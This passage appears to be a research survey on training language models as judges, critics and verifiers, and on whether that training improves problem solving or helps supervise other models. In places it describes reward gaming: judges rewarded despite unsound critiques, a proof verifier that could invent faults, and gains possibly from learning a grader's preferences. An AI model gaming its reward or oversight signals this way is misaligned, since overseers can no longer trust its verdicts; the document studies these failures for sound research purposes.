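*CompassJudger-1*, a 2024 study of text-only judges, was one source of the idea that training a model to judge might improve its other abilities. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* and reported that it held. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with supervised fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples, most of them judgments written by GPT-4o. They then used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a good output relative to a bad one, on another 20,000 pairs of the model's own judgments.

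The resulting model, RISE-Judge, averaged 83.4 on seven general tests, against 83.1 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's assistant made from the same base model. Yu and colleagues conclude that a small amount of judging data can improve general ability about as much as large-scale training does. Their results can't support this because they don't include the base model's scores. If the base model already averaged 83, neither form of training meaningfully raised the average.

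The comparison with the Instruct model also depends on the test. RISE-Judge scored 3.0 and 1.1 points higher on two Chinese-language knowledge tests, and slightly lower on school maths and the English MMLU. Its training prompts were designed to be 60% Chinese, which may have helped. About a fifth of the training data was ordinary conversation, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, tested RISE-Judge on harder material while presenting a judge of their own. They too measured problem solving, with these results:

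| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.4 | 34.9 | 12.6 | 73.2 | 47.9 |
| RISE-Judge, 7B | 51.6 | 32.3 | 12.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| CompassJudger-2, 7B | 52.6 | 39.4 | 14.4 | 74.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.9 | 42.9 | 30.5 | 79.9 | 70.2 |
| RISE-Judge, 32B | 67.9 | 42.9 | 27.5 | 62.9 | 61.5 |
| CompassJudger-2, 32B | 69.2 | 50.5 | 25.2 | 79.5 | 83.3 |

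RISE-Judge never beats the Instruct model here, and it is much worse at following instructions (IFEval) and at open-ended requests (ArenaHard). Since it started from the base model, it may never have learned these skills, so the gap doesn't prove that learning to judge destroyed them. But the gap is evidence against the claim that training to judge can replace ordinary training.

CompassJudger-2 is a fairer test of whether training a model to judge also improves its other abilities, because Zhang and colleagues started from the Instruct models. The results are mixed. On GPQA Diamond, the two models answered 9 and 15 more of the 198 questions correctly, but both gains are less than two standard errors. Coding scores rose slightly for the smaller model and fell by 5.4 points for the larger one. Neither model's AIME 2025 score changed.

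The 13-point gain on ArenaHard may reflect the model learning which answers the test's grader prefers. The grader is a language model that compares answers, and Zhang and colleagues had put its judging instructions into their training prompts. The training also used general instruction data and judgments written by a 72-billion-parameter model. When the team removed the general data, general ability fell and judging hardly changed. Removing one set of the larger model's judgments lowered scores on tests including GPQA Diamond and ArenaHard, so the judgments contributed something, though perhaps by passing on the larger model's knowledge.

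### Text judges that reason

Several newer text judges use reinforcement learning on preferences, much as *LLaVA-Critic-R1* did. *J1* (2025) rewards verdicts that are correct and stay the same when the order of the two answers is reversed. *JudgeLRM* (2025) rewards small models for scoring the answers of two assistants well, and reports better judging than DeepSeek-R1. *RM-R1* (2025) first trains the model to imitate high-quality reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning. If an *RM-R1* model solved more problems than its starting model, the imitated reasoning would be an obvious explanation, so finding out what judging added would require comparing the model after each stage.

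These projects emphasise their results on judging, which they set out to improve. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), for instance, compares its judges' choices with human preferences on the RewardBench and PandaLM tests. Such scores don't establish whether direct transfer occurs, as UnifiedReward-Think's results show. *Reward Reasoning Model* also trains a judge on the same data without written reasoning, which makes it a good basis for testing direct transfer. Testing both judges and their starting model on maths problems would show whether any transfer depends on reasoning before the verdict.

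Like a verifier, a judge can earn its reward without reasoning well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a judge can choose correctly between two answers while giving an unsound critique, which training then reinforces. This is another reason to expect less transfer from training on preferences than from training on problems, where lucky guesses are rarer.

*MENLO* (2025), which trains models to judge how natural a text sounds in 47 languages, also found that SFT failed, as it did in the vision study. SFT on bare labels lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 3.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 2.9. After SFT, models like Qwen3-4B that normally reason before answering tended to copy the prompt's placeholder, "Your analysis and reasoning here", instead of reasoning. These figures cover only judging, but a model that has stopped reasoning would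 probably do worse on hard problems too.

### Judges that became narrower

The strongest reason to expect no transfer comes from earlier judge models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four that were trained to imitate the judgments of GPT models or people. Each did well at the kind of judging it was trained on and badly at other kinds. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time, and its scores correlated strongly with GPT-4's (0.86). When asked which of two answers was better, it matched the labels on another judge's test only 25% of the time. Scoring the two answers separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%.

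Huang and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which the wrong answer was more polished. All four judges preferred the wrong answer more than half the time on each of four sets of these pairs, whereas GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77% of cases. Two of the judges did not reason before judging when told to, and kept to the format they had learned. A much smaller model that only sorts text into categories scored 81.3% on one judge's own test, close to that judge's 82.4%.

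Huang and colleagues conclude that the training turned general models into single-task classifiers. This is plausible, but they compare the judges mainly with GPT-4 rather than with the same open models before training, so some of the weaknesses may predate the training. The experiments also measure judging rather than problem solving. A model that no longer follows a changed instruction about judging would probably have trouble with other tasks too, but we can't tell from these results how much mathematical ability it has lost.

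Later work finds similar limits. *CompassJudger-1* (2024) reports that some judges with high scores on RewardBench could no longer follow the instructions for other common evaluations. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) finds that most fine-tuned judges struggle to judge answers from models newer than those in their training data. Both results measure only judging, but if practice at judging doesn't reliably carry over even to other judging tasks, a developer has little reason to assume it will carry over to solving problems, and has to test for it each time.

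## Learning to locate errors

Random guessing succeeds much less often when a model has to locate the first error in a solution than when it judges whether the solution is correct or picks the better of two answers. In a ten-step solution, the first error could be in any of the ten steps, or there could be no error, so a random guess is right one time in eleven. If all eleven possibilities are equally likely, the label carries log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a correct-or-incorrect label whose two values are equally likely.

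The model then earns fewer rewards by luck. Suppose it understands 30% of the solutions it checks and guesses on the rest. With two possible verdicts, it earns a reward on 30% + 70%/2 = 65% of the solutions, and more than half of those rewards are lucky. With eleven options, it earns a reward on 30% + 70%/11 ≈ 36.4%, and only 17.5% of those rewards are lucky.

Models don't guess uniformly, though. If half the training solutions are sound, always answering "none" earns half the rewards, a shortcut like the one that unbalanced labels offer a verifier. ProcessBench, a test in which a model names the first wrong step in a maths solution, guards against this by combining two scores:

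F1 = 2 × S × E / (S + E)

where S is the share of sound solutions that the model passes and E is the share of flawed ones in which it finds the first error. A model that always answers "none" has S = 1 and E = 0, so its F1 is zero.

Locating an error also takes more than solving the problem. A verifier can reject the coat solution from its final price alone, but it has to follow someone else's reasoning to identify step 2 as the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggle to find a student's first mistake even with a reference solution. A corrected version of the student's solution helped much more. Practice at locating errors might therefore teach careful checking, but it might also involve less problem-solving than verdict training.

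### Spotting replaced words

The idea that a model can learn general skills by finding errors is older than today's chatbots. BERT, the standard method for training text models around 2019, hid about 15% of the tokens in a passage and trained the model to fill them in. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) used a small generator to fill the gaps with plausible words, then trained a second model to classify every token as original or replaced. For instance, the second model should flag "roof" in "The shop raised the roof by 25%".

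The team then discarded the generator and fine-tuned the second model on GLUE, a set of language tests covering grammar, sentiment, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. These are the average scores for models of the same size and training compute:

| Parameters | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| 110 million | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| 335 million | 87.2 | 89.0 |

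After an eighth of its training, the smallest ELECTRA model scored 76.0, already higher than BERT. The largest performed about as well as RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, with less than a quarter of the compute. It also scored 89.6 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, compared with 87.5 for the BERT model the team trained itself.

Most of this advantage came from getting feedback on every token rather than from looking for errors. When Clark and colleagues trained the 110-million-parameter model to spot replacements only at the 15% of positions they had masked, it scored 82.4, barely above BERT. The full method scored 85.0. Training the model to predict the original word at every position gave 84.3, so a model trained to produce words rather than detect errors could still get three quarters of the gain over BERT.

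*ELECTRA* is only a distant precedent for oversight training, because its models learned language from scratch and classify text instead of writing it, whereas a modern critic usually starts as a capable assistant. Its finding about generator size is still relevant to training critics. The method worked best when the generator was a quarter to half the size of the model trained to detect the words it replaced, possibly because a stronger generator made the errors too hard to find.

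### Finding the false phrase in a caption

*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle to models that accept both images and text. The task used human-written image captions averaging 196 words. In each caption, GPT-4 replaced one description with a similar but false one, such as a different colour, count or object. The model had to find the false phrase, given the image and the altered caption.

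The reward was 0.9 for the right phrase plus 0.1 for the right layout. A caption of 196 words contains 195 pairs of neighbouring words, so a random two-word guess would be right about 0.5% of the time. However, the model could copy extra words around the phrase and still earn the reward, which gave it an incentive to copy long stretches of the caption. The smaller trained model probably didn't rely on this, because it improved greatly on a separate test that required an exact match. Every training caption contained an error, so "none" was never a correct answer, but the critic also never practised approving a correct caption.

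The team made 875,000 altered captions and used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Both improved on all eight general tests.

| Test | 7B, before | 7B, after | 72B, before | 72B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual maths) | 67.8 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| MathVision (visual maths) | 23.6 | 25.7 | 35.2 | 40.1 |
| MathVerse (visual maths) | 44.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 59.8 |
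| CharXiv (charts) | 41.4 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| VLMsAreBlind (simple shapes) | 49.3 | 52.6 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 50.6 | 52.0 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| MMStar (general) | 61.7 | 61.9 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| MM-Vet (general) | 66.0 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Average | 50.6 | 53.0 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

In a sample of the source images, 59% were ordinary photographs, 10% were documents or charts and 7% were abstract, but the gains were largest on charts, shapes and visual maths, and smallest on the general tests. The share of the models' own captions that mentioned an object not in the picture also fell, from 28.0% to 25.2% for the smaller model and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the larger.

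Gains in all sixteen comparisons are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of test questions. They could still come from something other than learning to find errors, because Wang and colleagues compare their models only with the untrained versions and with other developers' models. They include no runs with format-only or random rewards, and none that used the same compute to train on solving problems. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* gives a rough guide to the effect of format. Format-only training of the same 7-billion-parameter model added 0.6 points on a different set of tests, which would leave most of the 2.4-point gain here unexplained. Copying GPT-4 is not a serious worry, since the reward depends only on the altered phrase. But both models belong to one family, and all eight tests are older than the models, so leaked questions remain possible.

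The results on finding errors fit the team's explanation less well. On ViCrit-Bench, a set of 607 captions with planted errors, the smaller model's score rose from 21.9% to 35.6%. The larger model's score rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%, or about four more captions, yet it gained more on the general tests. If better error-finding had caused the general gains, the smaller model should have gained more on those tests.

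The larger model did improve at finding some kinds of error, though its total obscures this. It found many more errors of colour (36% to 49%) and count (26% to 40%), but far fewer errors in text within the image (54% to 25%). The smaller model also got worse at finding text errors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unbalanced training data. Both models still improved on charts, where reading text matters. The training may have taught them to look more carefully when they answer questions, even where they got worse at finding errors. Or it may simply have brought out longer and better reasoning, as almost any suitable reward might have done.

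Wang and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.96 between ViCrit-Bench scores and general scores across ten open models. They write that the models rank "in precisely the same order" on both, but the smaller trained model beats InternVL2.5-78B at finding errors (35.6% to 32.7%) and trails it on the general tests (53.0 to 58.8). One would expect a strong correlation if better models are better at most things. The exception is a model trained to find errors, and its general ability didn't keep pace with that skill.

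### Does it help text models solve problems?

The evidence on text models is limited. Few studies train a model to find wrong steps and then test its problem solving, and nearly all of those also include other training, usually practice at correcting the errors.

*Critic-CoT* comes closest to separating the two. It trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on step-by-step critiques of maths solutions, partly written by GPT-4 Turbo, and on corrected solutions that resumed from the first wrong step. It kept a critique of a wrong solution only if the correction reached the right answer. A critique that flagged a correct step before the first real error could also pass this filter, but in a manual check of 200 critiques of wrong solutions, about 85% had identified the first real error and the reason for it. *Critic-CoT* then trained versions on parts of the data. The scores are for single answers, without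 critique at run time.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 50.4 |
| Bare step labels in place of critiques | 88.0 | 50.4 |
| Written critiques only | 91.2 | 52.8 |
| Corrected solutions only | 92.0 | 55.4 |
| Critiques and corrected solutions | 91.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own solutions | 90.7 | 48.0 |

Training models to label each step as correct or incorrect, without explanation, did not improve their problem solving. Written critiques raised scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points, but the difference between two models on MATH-500 has a standard error of about three points, so these gains could be due to chance. Corrected solutions helped more, and learning to write them is also practice at solving problems. On MATH-500, training on the full mixture clearly beat training to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's solutions, so copying solutions can't easily explain the mixture's gain.

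The benefits of the mixture also carried over to programming. After training on the MATH problems, the model solved 84.1% of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, up from 76.2%, and its score on AGIEval, a collection of standardised exams, rose from 56.6% to 59.8%. But the version trained on school maths gained only 1.2 points in programming and lost 1.9 on the exams. It is unclear how much locating errors contributed to either result, because both versions had also practised correcting them.

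Imitating step-level critiques lowered a smaller model's maths scores. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length on 5,056 of its own solutions, with a GPT-5 critique inserted after every step. Its average on five maths tests fell from 41.2% to 39.1%. They attribute the drop to a shift in the model's output style. Length may also have contributed, since only 54% of the model's answers ended in a readable final critique.

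Reinforcement learning then raised the average to about 48%, but most of that training rewarded correct answers. The reward for critiques was added later and depended only on the critique's verdict on the final answer. A comparison run without that reward could show whether critiquing contributed to solving, but Xu and colleagues report only how well that run critiques. The reward raised the share of wrong steps that the model flagged from 31.6% to 57.3%, as judged by GPT-5-mini. Writing out critiques while solving made almost no difference to accuracy (48.4% with them and 48.5% without).

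### Planted errors and a model's own

A cleaner experiment on tiny models and artificial tasks had a largely negative result. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) used SFT to train three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the worked examples, the researchers planted one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They excluded the wrong steps from the training loss so that the models would learn to recognise and repair errors but not to make them. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on clean examples alone.

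Error training brought little or no improvement in multiplication. In Sudoku, the Qwen and Llama models gained roughly 10%, and the Gemma model gained nothing.

The models had learned to find planted errors but often missed real ones. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of the errors its cleanly trained copy made. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. Even when Qwen recognised a real multiplication error, it often failed to fix it, and in a quarter of cases it repeated the same mistake.

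The planted errors resembled real ones. Wu and colleagues took 100 real multiplication errors from each model and drew 10,000 planted alternatives for each error. At least 95% of the real errors appeared word for word among the planted ones. The difference was in context, because a model makes a given slip where it looks right to the model, while a program plants it anywhere. This is a problem for developers who hope to train an overseer cheaply on planted errors, and it also suggests why such training may do little for problem solving. *ViCrit* is more encouraging, since its models made fewer errors in their own captions, but it used reinforcement learning and much larger models.

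Reinforcement learning on flawed partial solutions has also made a model better at recovering from errors without making it better at solving ordinary problems. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B partial solutions containing one error and rewarded it for reaching the right answer anyway. On problems without a flawed opening, it scored 41%, the same as a copy trained in the ordinary way. Training on reasoning errors helped recovery more than training on calculation errors, and a mixture worked best. Because the model never had to say where the error was, this is closer to the planted-error test that Chen and colleagues used on their verifiers than to training a critic.

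### Studies that measure only detection

Most work on locating errors doesn't address direct transfer. *DeepCritic* trains a model with SFT and then reinforcement learning to return the number of the first wrong step. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a model write its own training critiques given a reference solution, stopping at the first error. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that a critic can find wrong steps on ProcessBench without receiving rewards for individual steps.

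The same is true of code and agents. *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) tests whether training on bugs within one programming language helps a model detect bugs that arise between languages, which is transfer from one detection task to another. The nearest evidence on writing code is still the study by Ruan and colleagues, whose models judged whole programs without having to locate the bug.

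Several steps in an agent transcript can be wrong at once, so *SCOPE* (2026) includes a strict measure that counts a prediction as right only if it names all the wrong steps and no others. Ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, so a random guess would almost never be right, and the label could in principle teach a model a lot. So far, researchers have mostly used such labels to shape a generator's rewards or to improve an agent, as in *MiRL* (2026), where a critic flags an agent's bad steps and a teacher supplies better ones.

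Testing direct transfer would not take much more work, because *DeepCritic* already has labels for both the first wrong step and the overall verdict. A team could train one copy of a model to name the first wrong step in each solution, a second to judge whether the same solutions are correct, and a third with random rewards. It could then compare how well all three and the untrained model solve new problems.

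## Critics that improve other models

A critic only has to tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance to help other models improve, so it can help them even when critique training doesn't make the critic itself better at solving problems.

### What a filter adds

Suppose a generator gets 40% of its answers right, and a verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. The generator needs an average of two attempts for each accepted answer.

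The same sum is simpler in odds:

odds after filtering = odds before × T/F

where T is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and F is the share of wrong ones. Here 40/60 × 80/30 ≈ 1.78, which is 64%. Only the ratio matters. A verifier that accepts 8% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones filters just as well, but needs 20 attempts per accepted answer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement "verifier gain":

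verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example the gain is 24 points. The accuracy of the verdicts is a poor substitute for this measure. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything gives 90% correct verdicts and adds nothing.

Lu and colleagues present verifier gain as the improvement a system approaches if the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In the example, this holds only if all the problems are about equally hard. Suppose instead the generator solves half the problems 80% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 40%, and if it makes one attempt per problem, accepted answers are still right 64% of the time. But if it keeps trying, it gets 91% of the first half right and none of the second, for an average of about 46%. The 64%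 figure describes a system that may decline to answer. In tests on 144 pairs of models, the predicted gain did track the real one, and more closely with ten attempts than with three, so the measure is at least useful for comparing pairs.

### Similar models make poor checkers

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain for 37 models, none specially trained in verification, on nine tests of maths, logic and knowledge. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. Across families, the gain was also smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. LLaVA-Critic-R1 chose among 128 of its own answers, which is the arrangement that produced the least gain in this study.

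Qwen models post-trained in reasoning gained less from checking their own solutions than their base versions did, but were more useful as checkers of other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check their work while solving problems. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

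Counting phrases is a crude way to measure checking, and a ceiling effect may explain part of the pattern. A generator that is right 90% of the time can't gain more than 10 points from any filter, and the mistakes that survive better reasoning are probably harder to spot. But this ceiling doesn't explain why the same training makes a model better at checking models from other families. A developer who wants a dependable overseer has good reason to pick one unlike the model it oversees, and that choice also tends to produce the largest indirect gain.

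### When checking is easier than producing

The generation–verification gap has two common measures. One compares how accurately a model checks answers with how accurately it produces them. The other is the improvement from using the model's verdicts to select answers. The first measure needs a correction for guessing, so *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) subtracts the score that a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. In the filtering example, 74% of the verdicts are correct, but calling every answer wrong would score 60%, so only 14 points reflect skill.

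The size of the gap depends on the task. Checking a finished Sudoku takes much less work than completing one, but confirming a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic and maths problems than on tests of specialised knowledge.

A model can improve by training on its own verdicts, even though they contain no information from outside. In a theoretical paper that Lu and colleagues cite, Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of self-improvement as sharpening. The model already gives good answers some of the time, and training makes the answers it judges to be good more probable. If the generator in the example learned to reproduce only accepted answers, it would be right 64% of the time with no verifier at run time.

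A second round might add nothing. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it will accept everything the sharpened generator writes, including the 36% that is wrong. Further progress then requires a better verifier.

The gap between recognising a fact and stating it changes during training. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, but in most models this gap closed with more training. When the training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the original facts much faster than the ability to recognise them, and the gap reopened. When new sentences changed a fact, the models stated the new answer but could still accept the old one as well.

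Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. By the filtering formula, filtering at those rates would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. That estimate is too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the false scores and a model is probably less likely to reject its own mistakes. GPT-5.4 could neither state nor check very obscure facts, and it could do both for well-covered ones, so a filter helps most with facts in between.

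### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a system in which the verifier and the generator improve in turn. Its task was to write mathematical proofs, for which no answer key can settle whether the reasoning is sound. The training had five parts:

1. **Graded proofs.** The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of them as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).
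2. **Verifier.** Reinforcement learning trained a model to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the predicted grade and the expert's, provided the layout was right.
3. **Meta-verifier.** A verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right grade and inventing the faults. Experts therefore graded the verifier's analyses, and the team trained another model to predict those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this model's score made invented faults costly.
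4. **Generator.** The generator wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's grade from the verifier counted for 0.76 of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment for 0.24.
5. **Automatic labelling.** As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and meta-verification checked the faults it reported. If enough of the harshest analyses passed this check, the proof received their grade. If no analysis found a genuine fault, it received 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

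The fourth step rewards the generator for assessing its own proofs honestly. A generator that calls a worthless proof perfect gets 0, one that correctly explains why the proof fails gets up to 0.24, and one that writes a perfect proof and recognises it gets 1. The third step also seems to have worked, since the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy, though the meta-verifier assigned those scores. By the last two rounds, automatic labels had entirely replaced human ones.

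The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The scores depended partly on a large search at run time, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, and allowed up to 16 rounds of revision. On 91 easier problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without revising its proofs, but the team's own verifier graded that comparison, and the generator had been trained to score well with that verifier.

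In each round, the team trained the verifier first and then trained the generator, starting from the verifier's weights, to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The contest results could therefore include direct transfer as well as gains from the verifier's rewards and from run-time search. Shao and colleagues report no run in which the generator started from the model as it was before verification training, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Verify-Alter, which alternates between training one model to solve and to judge, mixes the effects in a similar way.

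### Separating the critic's weights from the generator's

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports a small experiment that separates the critic's effect as a training signal from direct transfer through shared weights. The critic sees an expert's answer next to the generator's and has to pick out the expert's, while the generator earns rewards for fooling it. Normally one model plays both parts. On a set of maths problems, this setup raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 29.6% to 41.3%. When the critic had its own weights, the score reached 39.4%, so 9.8 of the 11.7 points remained with no possibility of direct transfer. The other 1.9 points are no larger than the standard error of either score. The critic doesn't account for all of the 9.8 points, because plain SFT on the experts' answers reached 35.7%.

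In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) kept the judge separate from the model being trained throughout. They used the judge to reward Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 maths problems without giving it the correct answers. The scores are averages over five maths contests.

| Source of the rewards | Generator's score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| An untrained copy of the generator | 38.8 |
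| Qwen3-32B, with no training as a judge | 41.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with no training as a judge | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge this generator's answers | 43.4 |

Most of the indirect gain in this experiment came from using a much larger model as the judge, even without oversight training. Training the judge added only 1.5 points, nearly all of it from one contest, HMMT 2024, where the trained judge led by 6.6 points. On the other four contests, its average lead was 0.3 points. It did somewhat better on physics problems, where the generator reached 18.8% with the trained judge and 16.5% with the untrained one.

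The comparison also lacks a run with random rewards, which matters because the generator is a Qwen model. But rewards from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left the average at 35.7, almost where it started, so not every judge's rewards improved the generator.

### Critics that guide revision

A written critique can do more than accept or reject an answer, because the generator can use it to revise. Let p be the share of answers that are right before revision, K the chance that a right answer stays right, and R the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Then

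share right after revision = p × K + (1 − p) × R

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to simulate a weak critic (K = 0.7, R = 0.15) and a strong one (K = 0.9, R = 0.3). One round with the weak critic raises a generator's accuracy from 10% to 20.5%. If the generator starts at 40%, its accuracy falls to 37%, because the critic spoils more right answers than it repairs wrong ones. If the rates stay constant, repeated revision moves any generator's accuracy towards R/(1 − K + R), which is 33% for the weak critic and 75% for the strong one.

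Xie and colleagues then trained a real critic, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming, using a method called CTRL. They first used SFT on critiques written with access to test results. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the critic whenever a generator, a fixed copy of the original Qwen model, produced a correct program after receiving its critique. During evaluation, the critic had no access to test results. The scores below are the percentages of programs that passed all their tests.

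| Critic | CodeContests, 1 round | 5 rounds | LiveCodeBench, 1 round | 5 rounds | MBPP+, 1 round | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 8.36 | 9.21 | 32.14 | 29.64 | 77.83 | 76.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 12.48 | 32.32 | 32.86 | 77.46 | 74.60 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 16.24 | 33.21 | 33.39 | 78.84 | 78.68 |

Without any critique, the generator scored 7.88% on CodeContests, 30.54% on LiveCodeBench and 77.83% on MBPP+. CTRL raised the CodeContests score to 11.76% after one revision and 16.24% after five. Xie and colleagues report the larger increase as a relative gain of 106.1%, which is 8.4 percentage points from a low baseline. Five revisions with the untrained critic reached 9.21%, so about 7 points came from training the critic. With a critic trained only with SFT, the score after one revision was 8.36%, the same as with the untrained critic.

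The gains were much smaller on the other two tests. The MBPP+ results fit the revision formula well. The generator already solved most of the MBPP+ problems, so a critic had more correct programs it could break, and five rounds with either of the other critics made the results worse. CTRL did better there mainly because it left working programs alone.

### Helpful critics and discriminating ones

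Rewarding a critic for successful revisions doesn't guarantee that it will judge answers accurately. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that critics trained this way got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, but worse at judging the other. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious and tended to leave answers unchanged. It became too aggressive when the reward favoured repairs, and turned right answers into wrong ones.

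Their remedy is to reward correct verdicts first, then add a reward for successful revisions while continuing to reward correct verdicts. These are the results on MATH for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 critic, paired with a generator built from the same base model:

| Training of the critic | Correct verdicts | Generator after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9 |
| SFT | 66.5 | 44.2 |
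| SFT, then revision rewards (CTRL's method) | 69.3 | 46.1 |
| SFT, then verdict rewards | 78.7 | 45.9 |
| SFT, then verdict rewards, then both | 82.8 | 48.6 |

Verdict rewards produced a far more accurate critic than CTRL's method did, but improved the generator by about the same amount. Someone who wants a critic mainly to supervise a model could stop after training with verdict rewards, but would give up some accuracy, because adding the revision reward improved the verdicts as well as the revisions.

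For the 7-billion-parameter version, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points on three tests similar to the training data and 5.7 points on two others. Those figures compare a revised answer with a single first attempt, so they include the benefit of extra computation. But on MATH, Xi and colleagues found that a given number of answers with critique and revision beat a majority vote among three times as many plain answers.

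### Weak critics and stronger generators

Scalable oversight needs critics that can help models stronger than themselves. CTRL's critic did this on some tests. Five rounds of its critiques raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, while GPT-4o's own critiques left it at 20.6%. But on LiveCodeBench, the untrained Qwen critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested critics much weaker than the generator. With critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B's score on 60 AIME problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more correct answers. With critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4's score rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

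Only the IFEval gain is large, and some of it probably comes from giving the generator a second try. The experiment has no run in which the generator revises without a critique. The closest comparison used critiques chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even with these, Phi-4 gave at least one correct response in 16 tries on 88.0% of the IFEval prompts, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.8% with ordinary critiques.

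Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to keep the benefit without the critic. The model answers a question, the weak critic comments, and the model revises. If the revision is correct and the critique is relevant, they train the model to assign each token of its original answer, without seeing the critique, nearly the same probability as it would after reading the critique. Phi-4's average IFEval score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, a smaller Qwen model rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

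The method uses more than weak supervision, because selecting the critiques requires knowing which revisions are correct. Training directly on those correct revisions might have worked just as well, but Jin and colleagues don't report that comparison. Even so, the experiment shows that once a generator has learned from the critiques, it can keep the run-time improvement without the critic.
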